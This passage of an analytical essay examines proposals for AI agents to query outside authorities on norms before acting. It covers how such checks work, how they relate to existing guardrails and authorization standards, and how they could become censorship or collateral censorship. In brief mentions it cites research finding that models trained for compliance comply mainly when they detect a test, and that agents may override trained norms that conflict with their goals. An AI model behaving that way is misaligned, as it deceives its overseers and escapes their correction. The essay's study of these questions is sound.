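# Real-Time Norm Checks for AI Agents and the Risk of Censorship

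## How AI agents would ask outside authorities what is allowed

A real-time norm check is a proposed arrangement in which an AI agent asks an outside body, just before it acts, whether the action is allowed. AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as buying, publishing or sending messages, on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The company that runs the agent, or the model behind it, is the provider. The check happens at inference time, when the trained model is in use, rather than during training. Supporters want agents to respect laws and social norms that nobody could have written into them in advance. But whoever runs the outside body would also gain a say over what many agents publish, buy and read, and so over what the people those agents act for can do.

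The classification authority is the outside body that judges whether an agent's planned actions are allowed. A verdict is its answer to one query, such as "allowed" or "prohibited". The compliance layer is the software that sends the agent's planned actions to the authority and acts on the verdicts.

The fullest version of the idea is in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University. The essay begins with a test that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI, proposed in 2023: give an agent $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. To pass, the agent would have to commission market research, find a manufacturer (perhaps abroad), set prices, write advertisements, answer complaints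 and possibly hire people. Laws and customs apply to every step, and the principal will not be watching most of them.

### Why training cannot settle every norm

Providers mostly try to put norms into a model before release. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, the provider writes a list of principles, the model critiques its own outputs against them, and training uses those critiques. Hadfield and colleagues think both methods are worthwhile but argue that neither can give an agent all the norms it needs, because the norms it has to comply with are still being developed.

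Economists have long held that no contract can cover every situation, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) applies the same point to the rewards that designers specify for AI systems. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) gave the example of a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because nothing in its training covered vases. A human worker on the same terms, a dollar a box, walks around the vase because the worker can foresee a deduction from wages, dismissal or a bad reputation. The worker's contract is as incomplete as the robot's, but the worker fills the gap from outside the contract by working out how other people would judge the breakage.

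Those outside standards have gaps too. Laws are written in general terms, people disagree about how they apply, and courts have to settle the disagreements. Norms also change over time. Hadfield's example is mask wearing during the COVID pandemic, when a model that had stored one month's rule would have been wrong the next month. Norms differ between groups as well, and many are arbitrary. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of dress codes and greeting rituals, which communities enforce although nobody's welfare directly depends on them. Written principles don't keep up with this variation very well. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) says that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades. Among the failures of values written as plain text, it lists AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

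*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could learn what is allowed just by watching others, as a new employee does. A newcomer agent was placed in a simulated café, shop or similar space with five to nine scripted characters, all subject to one hidden rule drawn from a set of 50 deliberately arbitrary ones. It had 200 steps to work out the rule while running errands, and a red X marked anyone who broke it. The newcomer was then tested in fresh episodes, which counted as successes only if it finished its errand without a single violation. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, succeeded 55.3% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0% of the time. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false theory of the rule while other characters made 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and dropped the theory only after it was penalized itself.

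When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule outright, its success rate rose to 90.7%. This is the best evidence so far for a lookup service. Newer models have come out since, and the absolute scores have probably moved, but the comparison within one model shows where the difficulty lay: in finding the norm, much more than in obeying it. Wynn and colleagues found a related weakness in a different setting, where agents had to follow a hidden rule of style before others would share their reasoning. The agents copied individual quirks along with the enforced rule, and went on doing so when copying ate up a strict word limit. (Hadfield is a co-author of both experiments.)

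In NormGym, each community has one fixed rule, and the experimenters know what it is. A lookup service for norms in human societies would first have to decide what the norm is, often while people are arguing about it. The experiment supports telling agents the rule, but it doesn't show who should tell them.

Other researchers reach a similar design because they distrust training. According to *Norms at a Price* (2026), rewarding a model for compliant behaviour in tests selects for models that comply when they detect a test. It proposes moving firm prohibitions into the architecture around the model, so that forbidden options are unavailable, and leaving matters of judgement to trained dispositions and oversight. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes an external "governance graph" of rules that works the same way whatever kind of agent it governs. Both papers support keeping some rules outside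 the model, but that leaves open whether the rules belong to the principal, the provider, a trade body or a state.

### The classification institution

Hadfield and her co-authors fill that gap with a theory of how groups keep order. In this theory, a norm needs a shared label that marks some behaviour as punishable, and ordinary people willing to punish it, if only by criticism or by taking their business elsewhere. A classification institution is whatever produces the shared labels. In small bands of foragers, it was talk within the group. Later institutions included elders, kings, parliaments and juries, which Hadfield lists in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (Patel, 2025). For order to hold, the labels in a given domain must form a single scheme, and the institution must be stable, clear, general and neutral enough for people to go along with it. Hadfield applies this to AI in the interview,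 saying that a technically correct answer is of little use unless most people look at it and think it's fair.

The formal core is a function, which Hadfield and colleagues write as

C : S × A → {0, 1}

Here S is the set of possible states of the world and A is the set of possible actions. C labels each pair of a state and an action as permissible or impermissible. A second function, σ, describes how others respond to violations, so that an agent can also predict punishment. An agent new to a community does not know C, so it holds beliefs about C and revises them as evidence comes in. This process went badly in NormGym. An institution that answers queries would tell the agent the value of C for the case in question.

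The label in this formula depends on the state as well as the action, so a query has to describe the circumstances, which may be private. The formula also has only two labels. If a community decides to leave a matter to individuals, the label is "permissible", but there is no label for a question the community has not settled.

Certificate authorities and reputation networks are partial models for these checks. Certificate authorities are trusted companies and organisations that vouch for the identity of websites and can revoke a certificate when a site falls below standard. An adapted version might certify that an agent respects legal requirements, or that its provider has tuned it to local standards of civility. The essay acknowledges that today's certificate systems cannot check an agent's internal behaviour. Reputation networks, such as the seller ratings on shopping platforms, could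 attach a record of conduct to an agent's identity and let others refuse to deal with it. Both fit among the tools that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes for attributing actions to agents, shaping their interactions and remedying the harm they do.

The last model is the hash registry. Organisations such as Thorn keep databases of digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images, and platforms compare uploads against them. Hadfield and colleagues suggest wider uses, for illegal or "community-disapproved" material, including lists that parents and teachers would use to control what AI tutors may show. For abuse images, a fingerprint is nearly all the registry needs, because the images are illegal whoever holds them. The wider uses are a large step from this, because disapproved material is often lawful, and whether it is acceptable depends on the reader and the purpose,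 which a fingerprint does not record.

Because norms depend so heavily on context, the essay also proposes a new body, the Model Specification Institution. Democratic procedures with set rules, rather than AI developers, would select the members of citizen assemblies, expert panels, digital juries or oversight boards, much as law governs the selection of jurors. These members would write and maintain a specification document that states the norms. The institution would use the document to produce example datasets and reward models (programs that score behaviour) for providers to use in training. It would also run, or support others in running, a live interface that returns judgements to agents at inference time.

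Hadfield and colleagues allow both private and public versions. A trade association could set one up for members who choose to join. A state could provide one and require agents by law to respect legal requirements, for instance by checking whether a court order exists. When Hadfield presented the broader programme in 2025, an audience member objected that it might let whoever controls more of the agents concentrate power. Hadfield replied that aligning agents with human institutions does not mean giving agents a part in running them, and pointed to citizen juries as a way to keep people in charge. This reply addresses the risk of machines taking over the institution, but not the risk of people doing so.

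### One query, step by step

In the essay's example, a large retailer has an agent that chooses among perhaps thousands of suppliers by price, quality and reliability. The agent reads a message from a local elected official urging the retailer to stop buying from a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The essay sketches how an institution would judge this but does not specify the messages that would pass between the machines. Existing standards for computer access control give a good idea of what those messages would be.

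The choice of authority is the first point of control, before the official writes anything. In the trade-association version, the association writes a rule that members' agents must not respond to political pressure when selecting suppliers, and each retailer decides whether to sign up. If the authority belongs to the state and the law requires retailers to use it, they no longer have that choice.

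Next, something has to trigger a query. Dropping a supplier is a routine purchasing decision, and the compliance layer will send it for classification only if the retailer's staff or the provider has configured the layer to do so. If the trigger is too narrow, the authority never hears of the case, but a very broad trigger gives the authority a running record of the retailer's business.

Then the compliance layer composes the query. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a common format for such queries, in which an "enforcement point" asks a separate "decision point" whether an action may go ahead. *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (IETF, 2026), a draft for the internet's main technical standards body, notes that only five fields are mandatory: the type and identity of whoever is acting, the name of the action, and the type and identity of the thing it affects.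 For the retailer, these would be roughly "purchasing agent", the agent's ID number, "end contract", "supplier" and the supplier's name.

Those five fields are not enough. A retailer may drop a supplier for late deliveries, but the association's rule forbids dropping the same supplier to please an official. The query therefore has to include the reason for the action, along with the official's message and the supplier's politics. Whoever writes that description has much control over the verdict. If the agent reports only that the supplier "no longer meets requirements", the authority will probably allow the change and will have no way of knowing what was left out.

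The essay suggests that the specification's general wording might be enough for an agent to infer that punishing a political opponent is unacceptable. Variations on the case are harder for the authority to answer. If the official instead alleges unfair labour practices, the answer may depend on whether a court has found any or whether the law itself is in dispute. If the supplier insulted a wealthy local resident, dropping the supplier might uphold a norm of civility, or it might grant the rich a favour that ordinary people don't get. The interface could refer such questions to a human jury on the spot or return a prediction of what the jury would decide, with real juries regularly hearing some cases to keep the predictions accurate. Agents would generate so many queries that predictions would surely answer most of them. Control over the answers therefore lies with those who choose the jurors,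 those who train the predictor and those who decide which cases humans see.

Under the association's rule, the check returns "prohibited" for dropping the supplier, so the supplier keeps the contract. This protects a political opponent from reprisal. But if the specification instead steered agents away from critics of the local government, the same query through the same interface would make the reprisal automatic for every retailer whose agent asks.

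Both the agent and the outside authority can keep a record of their exchange. *Springdrift* (2026), a research prototype for running agents, illustrates what one might contain. In its worked example, a user tells an agent to bypass the operator and send an unreviewed report to an outside client. The software compares each of the user's two aims with each of three standing rules, finds that a legal rule outranks the request, and returns "PROHIBITED", listing the principle that settled each comparison. The operator writes those rules, and nobody can alter them while the system runs. An outside authority could keep a similar record. In the retailer's case, it would show who opposed the official, what the official asked for and what the retailer's agent proposed to do about it.

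How long such records are kept is a policy choice. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of inference-time controls, Ansari (2026) notes that OpenAI by default keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google's Vertex AI platform for 90. Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. The power to set the retention period and grant access to the logs is separate from the power to answer queries.

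After a refusal, the compliance layer stops the action, and the agent can look for another way to meet its goal or refer the matter to a person. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, a draft standard by McGuinness (2026), describes one way to seek approval after a denial. The decision point marks some denials as open to request. The enforcement point then files a request, a separate approval process runs, and the decision point evaluates the query again. The denial stands until that re-evaluation, so an approval alone does not permit the action. Applied to norm checks, this would let a manager at the retailer contest a verdict if the authority had marked it as contestable. A retailer in a voluntary scheme can also leave, while one under a legal mandate would have to go to court.

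The authority may also fail to answer because of a fault or an attack. The compliance layer must then either allow the action or hold it, and whoever sets that default decides whether an outage at the authority also stops the agents that depend on it.

### What already runs

The basic technology for these checks already exists. Commercial AI systems routinely use guardrails, which are rules or classifiers that screen what a model receives, says or does. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) sorts guardrails by where they act. Some work through training, and others through the prompt or by restricting the words a model can produce next. External classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard sort a model's inputs and outputs into fixed categories of harm, though they sometimes flag harmless content and miss harmful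 content. Frameworks such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails let developers combine several checks and specify which topics a conversation may cover. The newest kind, and the closest to the retailer's case, examines actions before they take effect, such as a call to another program or a change to a database.

The large providers screen content differently. Ansari found that Amazon sells a configurable filter, while OpenAI offers a free moderation interface that developers call before or after the main model. Google lets customers choose among five threshold settings for four categories of harm, and also applies some filters that customers cannot configure. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers and can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. All four also let customers restrict what an agent may do with its tools. Some customers run policy engines, which are programs that test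 each proposed action against rules written as code.

Software also routinely asks a separate service for permission. Gazitt and colleagues' interface for these requests became a final standard in January 2026, and Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0* adapts an earlier draft of it for the Dutch government. These systems handle access rights, such as whether an employee may open a file. The organisation that owns the file can answer because it made the rule. Whether a retailer may drop a supplier for insulting a rich neighbour is a different kind of question, even if the query uses the same format.

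| Function | Status in late 2026 | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Screening a model's inputs and outputs | In production at the four large providers Ansari surveyed | Provider, with some customer settings |
| Gating an agent's use of tools | In production at the same four | Provider and customer |
| Asking a separate decision point about access rights | Final technical standard | Owner of the resource |
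| Requesting approval after a denial | Draft standard | Owner of the resource |
| Certifying an agent's conduct | Proposed | Certificate authority |
| Verdicts on community norms | Proposed | Model Specification Institution |

Ansari's survey gives the best overall measure of readiness. It describes twenty mechanisms for governing AI at inference time: six that monitor, seven that verify what the monitoring reports, and seven that enforce limits. Fifteen already have what Ansari calls a commercial technical substrate in production at a major provider. This means that the basic technology is on sale, but Ansari adds that a complete governance mechanism needs assurances that most of these products lack. Of the other five, two are near-term, two need further research and one is speculative. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.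 None of the twenty is a publicly constituted body that rules on norms. The closest are the gates on agents' actions, which apply whatever policy the provider or customer has loaded.

Ansari also assesses which actors each mechanism could restrain. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources. None is adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer (an organisation that runs the AI system itself and has a government's resources). Against such a deployer, seventeen are inadequate and three give partial protection: secure hardware that attests to what it is running, cryptographic signing of tool calls, and rate limits. This is because nearly all of these controls run on a commercial provider's platform, and a state can run its own models on its own machines. Ansari is concerned with misuse of AI, but the finding also bears on censorship. Norm checks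 built from these mechanisms would bind the retailer, the supplier and anyone else who rents an agent from a large provider, but a government that hosted its own agents could leave the checks out.

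## When a compliance check is censorship

A retailer's agent that asks whether it may drop a supplier could get the answer "prohibited" for several reasons. A court may have ruled on the matter, the retailer's trade association may have a policy, the provider may not want its product used that way, or a government may be protecting a supplier it favors. The answer is the same in each case, but only some of these reasons make it censorship.

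A norm check is censorship when someone uses it to stop expression, association or access to information that human rights law protects, and the people affected did not choose the norm and have no practical way around it. The definition refers to human rights law rather than to "lawful speech" because a government could otherwise outlaw criticism of itself, block that criticism, and truthfully say that it had blocked nothing lawful.

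Law enforcement applies a public rule to conduct that the rule forbids, and a court can review the result. Content moderation is a platform's decision about what it will carry under its own terms. When a provider's model refuses a task, the company is deciding what its own product will help with, and the user can do the work by hand or go to a competitor. Any of these can turn into censorship if, for instance, an official dictates the platform's terms, so the labels settle little. Four questions are more useful:

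1. Who sets the norm: a legislature or court, a private body, the provider, or an official acting alone?
2. Must the agent consult the authority, either by law or because no usable agent works without it?
3. Is the action expressive or associational, such as publishing, reading, petitioning, donating or choosing whom to work with?
4. Can the person affected see the verdict and contest it?

The question about expression comes first because a check that doesn't restrict expression isn't censorship. If an authority wrongly stops an agent from ordering office chairs, someone has a grievance, but nobody has lost a chance to speak, read or associate. The other three questions are matters of degree. A silly rule in a voluntary scheme does its members little harm, since they can leave. An order closing an opposition newspaper is censorship even if the order is public. Secrecy makes things worse mainly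 by hiding who set the norm and how far it reaches.

When a state backs the norm, an established legal test also applies. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, lets a state restrict expression only if the restriction meets three conditions. It must be provided by law, which means a public rule precise enough for people to know what it forbids. It must serve a legitimate aim from a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. It must also be necessary. The UN committee that monitors the treaty interprets this to include proportionality, so a state may not use a broad measure where a narrower one would do. Article 22 sets similar conditions for restricting freedom of association.

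The first condition is hard for a live norm check to meet. A published specification might meet it, but a program that predicts what a jury would say gives people no text to consult beforehand.

*Speech without a Speaker* (Bassini, 2025) describes a case that shows how the test works, *Cengiz v Turkey* (2015). A Turkish court had blocked all of YouTube to stop access to ten web pages. The European Court of Human Rights found that the block had no basis in law and violated the right to receive and impart information. It accepted the applicants, who were law professors, as victims even though the order had not targeted them.

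### Five cases

| Case | Who sets the norm | Is the check compulsory? | Is the action expressive or associational? | Can the person affected see and contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a court order | A court | If the law requires the lookup | Seldom | Yes, by appeal |
| Matching known child abuse images | A legislature, with a registry keeping the list | Depends on the country | In form, but the law gives it no protection | Barely, since the list is secret |
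| Screening a payment against a sanctions list | A government | In effect, yes | Sometimes | The listed person usually can; others often cannot |
| Refusing to help draft a lawful petition | The provider or an authority | Depends on who refused | Yes | Seldom |
| Dropping a supplier for its politics | The retailer, its association or a state | Depends on who set the norm | Yes, on both sides | The supplier seldom can |

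Looking up a court order is the easiest case, because a judge set the norm after hearing the parties and the interface only has to report whether the order exists. But the order itself can be unlawful, as the Turkish one was, and a registry that reported it accurately would have spread the block to every agent that queried it.

Matching child abuse images easily passes the legal test. Legislatures have banned the images outright, the aim is to protect children, and a fingerprint match affects little besides the image itself. But the check is legitimate only as long as the list contains what the registry says it contains. Registries keep their lists secret because a public list would help offenders, so an agent that receives a match cannot tell whether the picture shows abuse or is a political cartoon that somebody added to the list.

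Screening payments against a sanctions list is usually law enforcement, since paying an arms dealer is not a form of expression. But blocking a donation, union dues or a subscription to a foreign newspaper can restrict expression. American sanctions law largely exempts books, films and other informational material, but a compliance layer that compares only names would miss the exemption. People on the list can generally apply to be removed, while someone who only shares a listed name may never learn why their payments keep failing.

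Whether refusing to help with the petition is censorship depends on who refused, though the user may see the same apology either way. If the provider wants a product that stays out of politics, its users have a worse product but can write the petition in other ways. If the provider would have helped but a compulsory authority returned "prohibited", the refusal is a clear case of censorship. It fails the necessity condition because a lawful petition threatens nothing on the treaty's list.

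Dropping a supplier for its politics is the hardest case because both businesses have rights. Refusing to trade can be political speech, and in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) the US Supreme Court protected a peaceful civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. A retailer is therefore free to drop the supplier of its own accord, though local discrimination law may limit that freedom. If a state authority steers every retailer's agent away from the supplier, it is punishing the supplier for its opinions. A trade association can bind willing members to ignore suppliers' politics, but a state that forced the same rule on all retailers would be forbidding political boycotts. It would have to show that no milder measure could protect suppliers from reprisal.

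### Is AI output protected speech?

The petition case assumes that a text drafted by an agent counts as expression. American lawyers disagree about this, and the answer affects how closely a court would examine a law requiring norm checks. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually survive strict scrutiny, which means the government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn.

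Salib, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech. The AI system has no constitutional rights. Its makers did not write the output, could not have predicted it and might well disagree with it. Users ask for an answer because they do not already have one, so it is no more their speech than a human's reply would be. Several scholars Salib discusses attribute the speech to programmers, users or the companies that own the systems. Salib argues that outputs would still get weaker protection. If a court treats them as tools for making speech, it would apply intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test. If it treats them as something people listen to, the government would need only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" interest.

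The main reply rests on the rights of listeners, so it does not require identifying a speaker. Bassini quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who wrote that for a reader, censoring a political novel written by an algorithm is as bad as censoring one by Tolstoy. At a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of the trade group NetChoice said that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read him. According to Bassini, the law professor Cass Sunstein concludes from this view that a rule against AI output critical of those in power would presumptively be unconstitutional, while a ban on using AI in examinations could stand because it does not depend on what the AI writes.

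It is less clear how strongly the law protects the listener's right. Sunstein relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government would not admit to the country. The Supreme Court recognised their interest in hearing him but ruled for the government because officials had given a legitimate and bona fide reason, which is the wording of Salib's weaker standard. But *Mandel* concerned immigration, where courts defer heavily to the government. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the same court struck down a rule that people had to send in a card before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them. That rule is much more like a compulsory norm check, so *Lamont* suggests that listeners would have a serious legal argument against one.

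Lower courts have barely begun to address the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to a report carried by the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls her position on speech plainly wrong, arguing that words strung together are speech and the only open question is whose. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, describes the group's brief, which asked for an immediate appeal and argued that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool.

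Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reports that the parties settled, so no appeal will resolve the question. The next test may be a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported in October 2026 that the plaintiff disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

This dispute matters less for norm checks when a person adopts what an agent produces. Someone who signs and sends a petition has made it their own speech, whoever drafted it. The same may be true of actions. Masnick, writing for Techdirt in August 2026, reported that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under federal hacking law. The ruling is about hacking, but the same reasoning would make a donation through an agent the donor's act, and the donor's rights would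 apply to it. The status of AI output matters most when an agent searches, summarises or answers questions, because then no human has adopted the words.

The First Amendment restrains governments and tends to protect private parties that refuse content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) argues that refusing content is also editorial judgement, so laws compelling or forbidding it are probably unconstitutional. Mei warns that this trend could separate the First Amendment from its democratic purposes. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled that blocking speech is protected but recommending it is not. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises this distinction.

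A provider that chose to follow an outside authority's verdicts could therefore call them its own editorial policy, but that argument might fail. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether any human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves removal decisions to an AI tool. The question applies even more strongly when the tool belongs to someone else.

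European law gives more weight to users' rights. Bassini argues that restrictions on AI output would face the same review under the European Convention on Human Rights as restrictions on other online speech. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to consider users' fundamental rights when they enforce their own terms, although Bassini doubts that AI providers fit the Act's categories.

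### The argument that norm checks could censor at scale

Governments already censor without AI agents. The case for worrying about norm checks in particular rests on five premises:

1. AI agents carry a growing share of speech, search and dealing.
2. Agents will ask classification authorities for verdicts and mostly obey them.
3. A few authorities will answer for many agents.
4. Whoever controls an authority can change its verdicts at once and unseen.
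5. The people affected cannot contest those verdicts.

If all five hold, whoever controls an authority could suppress a great deal of protected expression and association before anyone was able to object.

Agents are spreading. OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT, on 1 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). But the launch doesn't show how much speech or trade passes through agents. Agents might reorder stationery while people still write their own letters to the editor, and then an authority would control a lot of commerce but not much speech. The premise is most likely to hold for search and for jobs too large to do by hand, like the retailer's with its thousands of suppliers. At the Caucus panel, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that users are already seeking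 to understand the world through this "new mediator".

A compliance layer stops a prohibited action whatever the model proposes, but principals may not accept such a layer. Someone with an awkward task could choose an agent without one or run an open model at home. Law could close off the first option, and officials are already trying something similar. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The request concerns how one company builds its models rather than checks on every action, but it would make outside controls compulsory. People with the skill to run an open model will still be able to do so, but censorship can reach nearly everyone else.

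The premise about concentration has the least evidence behind it. The theory behind norm checks does favor concentration, because it holds that order in any one domain needs a single set of labels, and a standing jury system would be expensive to duplicate. But the theory also allows churches, workplaces and cities to keep their own norms, and Ruane noted that companies already supply safety policies for others to plug into their AI systems. A competitive market in verdicts is quite possible, but it would mostly help principals, because the supplier has to accept whichever authority the retailer picked.

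A change at the authority takes effect with the next query, and nobody has to install anything. Logs can expose the change, but only to someone who can read a large part of them. Suppose an authority has been prohibiting 2% of petition drafts and somebody quietly raises the figure to 4%. A single petitioner who is refused can't tell from that refusal that the rate has changed. A watchdog with about 1,140 comparable queries from before the change, and as many from after it, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

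A supplier that loses a contract because of a verdict has limited means of contesting it. Draft standards already describe how to request approval after a denial, but that request comes from the agent's side, so it helps the retailer and not the supplier. *Cengiz* suggests that courts will hear people whom a block affects only indirectly. However, the Turkish professors in that case could sue because they knew that YouTube was blocked, while a supplier that loses orders will probably blame its price.

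The premises about use, obedience and concentration are forecasts, and any of them could be wrong. If only the one about concentration is wrong, the danger is limited to particular trades or towns, where it could still be serious. Secrecy and the lack of appeal are design choices that the builders could change.

### Norms trained into the model

Someone could accept all five premises and still prefer outside checks because the alternative may be worse. Private laboratories already decide what agents will refuse, much of it in training. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) contrasts methods that compile a constitution into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with policy engines outside the model.

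Norms in the weights are very hard to inspect. Salib points out that even an older model such as GPT-3 has hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody can read a rule off them. He compares training with human feedback to teaching an unruly child good values, since it gives general guidance but leaves most of the detailed behaviour unchanged. If a model declines to draft petitions about one minister but not another, no line of code records the decision, and the laboratory may not know about it. Trained norms can also fail to constrain an agent. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom distinguish norms, which tell people what they must do, from rules, which add what will happen if they don't. *Institutional AI* uses this distinction to argue that training supplies only norms, which an agent may override when they conflict with its goal.

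An outside authority's verdicts can leave a record that other people can check. The authority can correct a wrong verdict for every agent at once, whereas a laboratory has to retrain or patch its model and then check what else has changed. That speed is dangerous if the authority is captured, but it also makes an honest authority's mistakes easy to fix. Hidden private control over what agents will write is a problem, and an authority with open records would be an improvement.

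But trained norms have advantages that this comparison leaves out. If a provider doesn't change a model after release, outsiders can give it the same thousand petitions, publish the results and compare it with its rivals. If the weights are public, they can also keep the old version. Competing laboratories make different mistakes, while a shared authority makes the same mistake everywhere. A model can also refuse without revealing to an outside body who wanted to petition against whom. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) prefers protecting AI output as speech to letting government determine what AI systems may say. That is a good argument against a compulsory state authority, but it doesn't apply to a voluntary one.

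The authority's control also adds to the provider's. An agent that consults an authority keeps whatever refusals its provider trained into it, and an "allowed" verdict does not oblige the model to help. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of lawful petitions and an authority independently blocks 5%, 9.75% of them will be refused. An outside check reduces private control only if providers agree to loosen their own rules for requests the authority allows.

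## Collateral censorship and who is liable for an agent's acts

Lawyers call it collateral censorship when an intermediary (a party that carries other people's speech) suppresses lawful speech because it fears liability. For example, a provider's model may refuse some lawful petitions because the provider earns almost nothing by helping with one and could pay a lot if one turns out to be defamatory. A norm check could therefore cause collateral censorship even if no official or company wants to silence anyone. How much it causes depends largely on who has to pay when an agent does wrong, which legislatures and courts can change.

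### From a bookshop to the internet

In 1956 a Los Angeles court sentenced Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old bookseller, to 30 days in jail over a pulp novel he had never read, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. California*. A city ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, and the California courts applied it whether or not the bookseller knew what the book contained. This is strict liability, under which a defendant is liable for a harm regardless of what he knew or how careful he was. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Smith v. California* (1959), even though Justice William Brennan's opinion assumed that the novel was obscene.

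Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who can go to jail for any book on his shelves will stock only the books he has inspected. Nobody can inspect many, so lawful books disappear along with the obscene ones, and the state restricts material it could not have banned directly. He called this self-censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered". California had compared its ordinance to food safety laws, which often impose strict liability on sellers. Brennan replied that the Constitution protects the books a frightened bookseller would leave out, but doesn't stop a state from making grocers overcautious about food.

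The ruling rejected only a law that required no knowledge, and it left open whether a state could make booksellers investigate. Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result but thought the victory might be Pyrrhic, since a city could add a few words about knowledge to its law and go on jailing booksellers. His worry applies to norm checks. A law that punishes only knowing distribution is fairly mild while distributors know little, but an authority that answers "prohibited" before every doubtful act gives them the knowledge that makes them liable.

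Michael Meyerson, a law professor, argued in 1995 that a distributor will stay further from the limits of the law than a speaker would, because it has no political belief or pride of authorship to weigh against the cost of a lawsuit (quoted in Wu 2011, *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*). He wanted carriers to be liable only if they took an active part in illegal speech or knew that an independent tribunal had already ruled against it. Such a tribunal hears the speaker before it rules, unlike a classification authority, though the two might look similar.

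Jack Balkin of Yale generalized the idea in 1999, in an article on employers who police their workers' talk to avoid harassment suits. An employer is liable for unlawful jokes and gains nothing from lawful ones, so it bans both. In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), Balkin described collateral censorship as something governments do deliberately. "Old-school" regulation punishes speakers and publishers, while "new-school" regulation targets search engines, payment systems and other services that speakers need, for instance by threatening them with liability unless they block what the government dislikes.

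*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) had already described where such pressure works. Because speakers on the internet can hide or live abroad, governments look for weak links between speaker and reader. Kreimer identified these as the companies that transmit data, the search engines and popular sites that direct attention, and the suppliers of specialised services such as payment. An AI agent can do all of these jobs by sending its principal's message, choosing which pages the principal sees, and paying for the subscription. Pressure on its provider therefore affects activities that used to run through several companies, any of which might have refused to comply.

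None of this quite explained why the law should protect an intermediary more than the speaker. Every liability rule for speech deters some speech, and if a rule deters too much, the obvious remedy is to change it for everyone. Wu's answer is that intermediaries censor more than original speakers would under the same rule. People write to build a reputation, warn others, get revenge or simply express themselves, and the website that carries their words shares none of those rewards. It may earn advertising revenue, but losing one post hardly affects that. It also knows less about the facts than the writer and has less time to check them. Contracts can't easily solve this problem, because nobody will negotiate over each comment and many users could never reimburse the website for a lawsuit.

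Wu drew two limits on immunity from this account. An apparent intermediary that has the interests of an original speaker should be liable as one. Immunity is also wrong where the law targets the intermediary's own conduct, as when an internet provider promises to scan a customer's e-mail for viruses but doesn't. James Grimmelmann's review, *Undiplomatic Immunity* (2011), credits Wu with separating two questions that most scholars had treated as one: how strong immunity should be, and when it should apply at all. AI agents mainly raise the second question.

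### The blocking threshold

Suppose an intermediary gains b from carrying an item and expects to pay L if the item is unlawful. If p is the probability that it is unlawful, carrying it is worth

b − pL

and blocking it is worth nothing. The intermediary therefore blocks whenever

p > b/L

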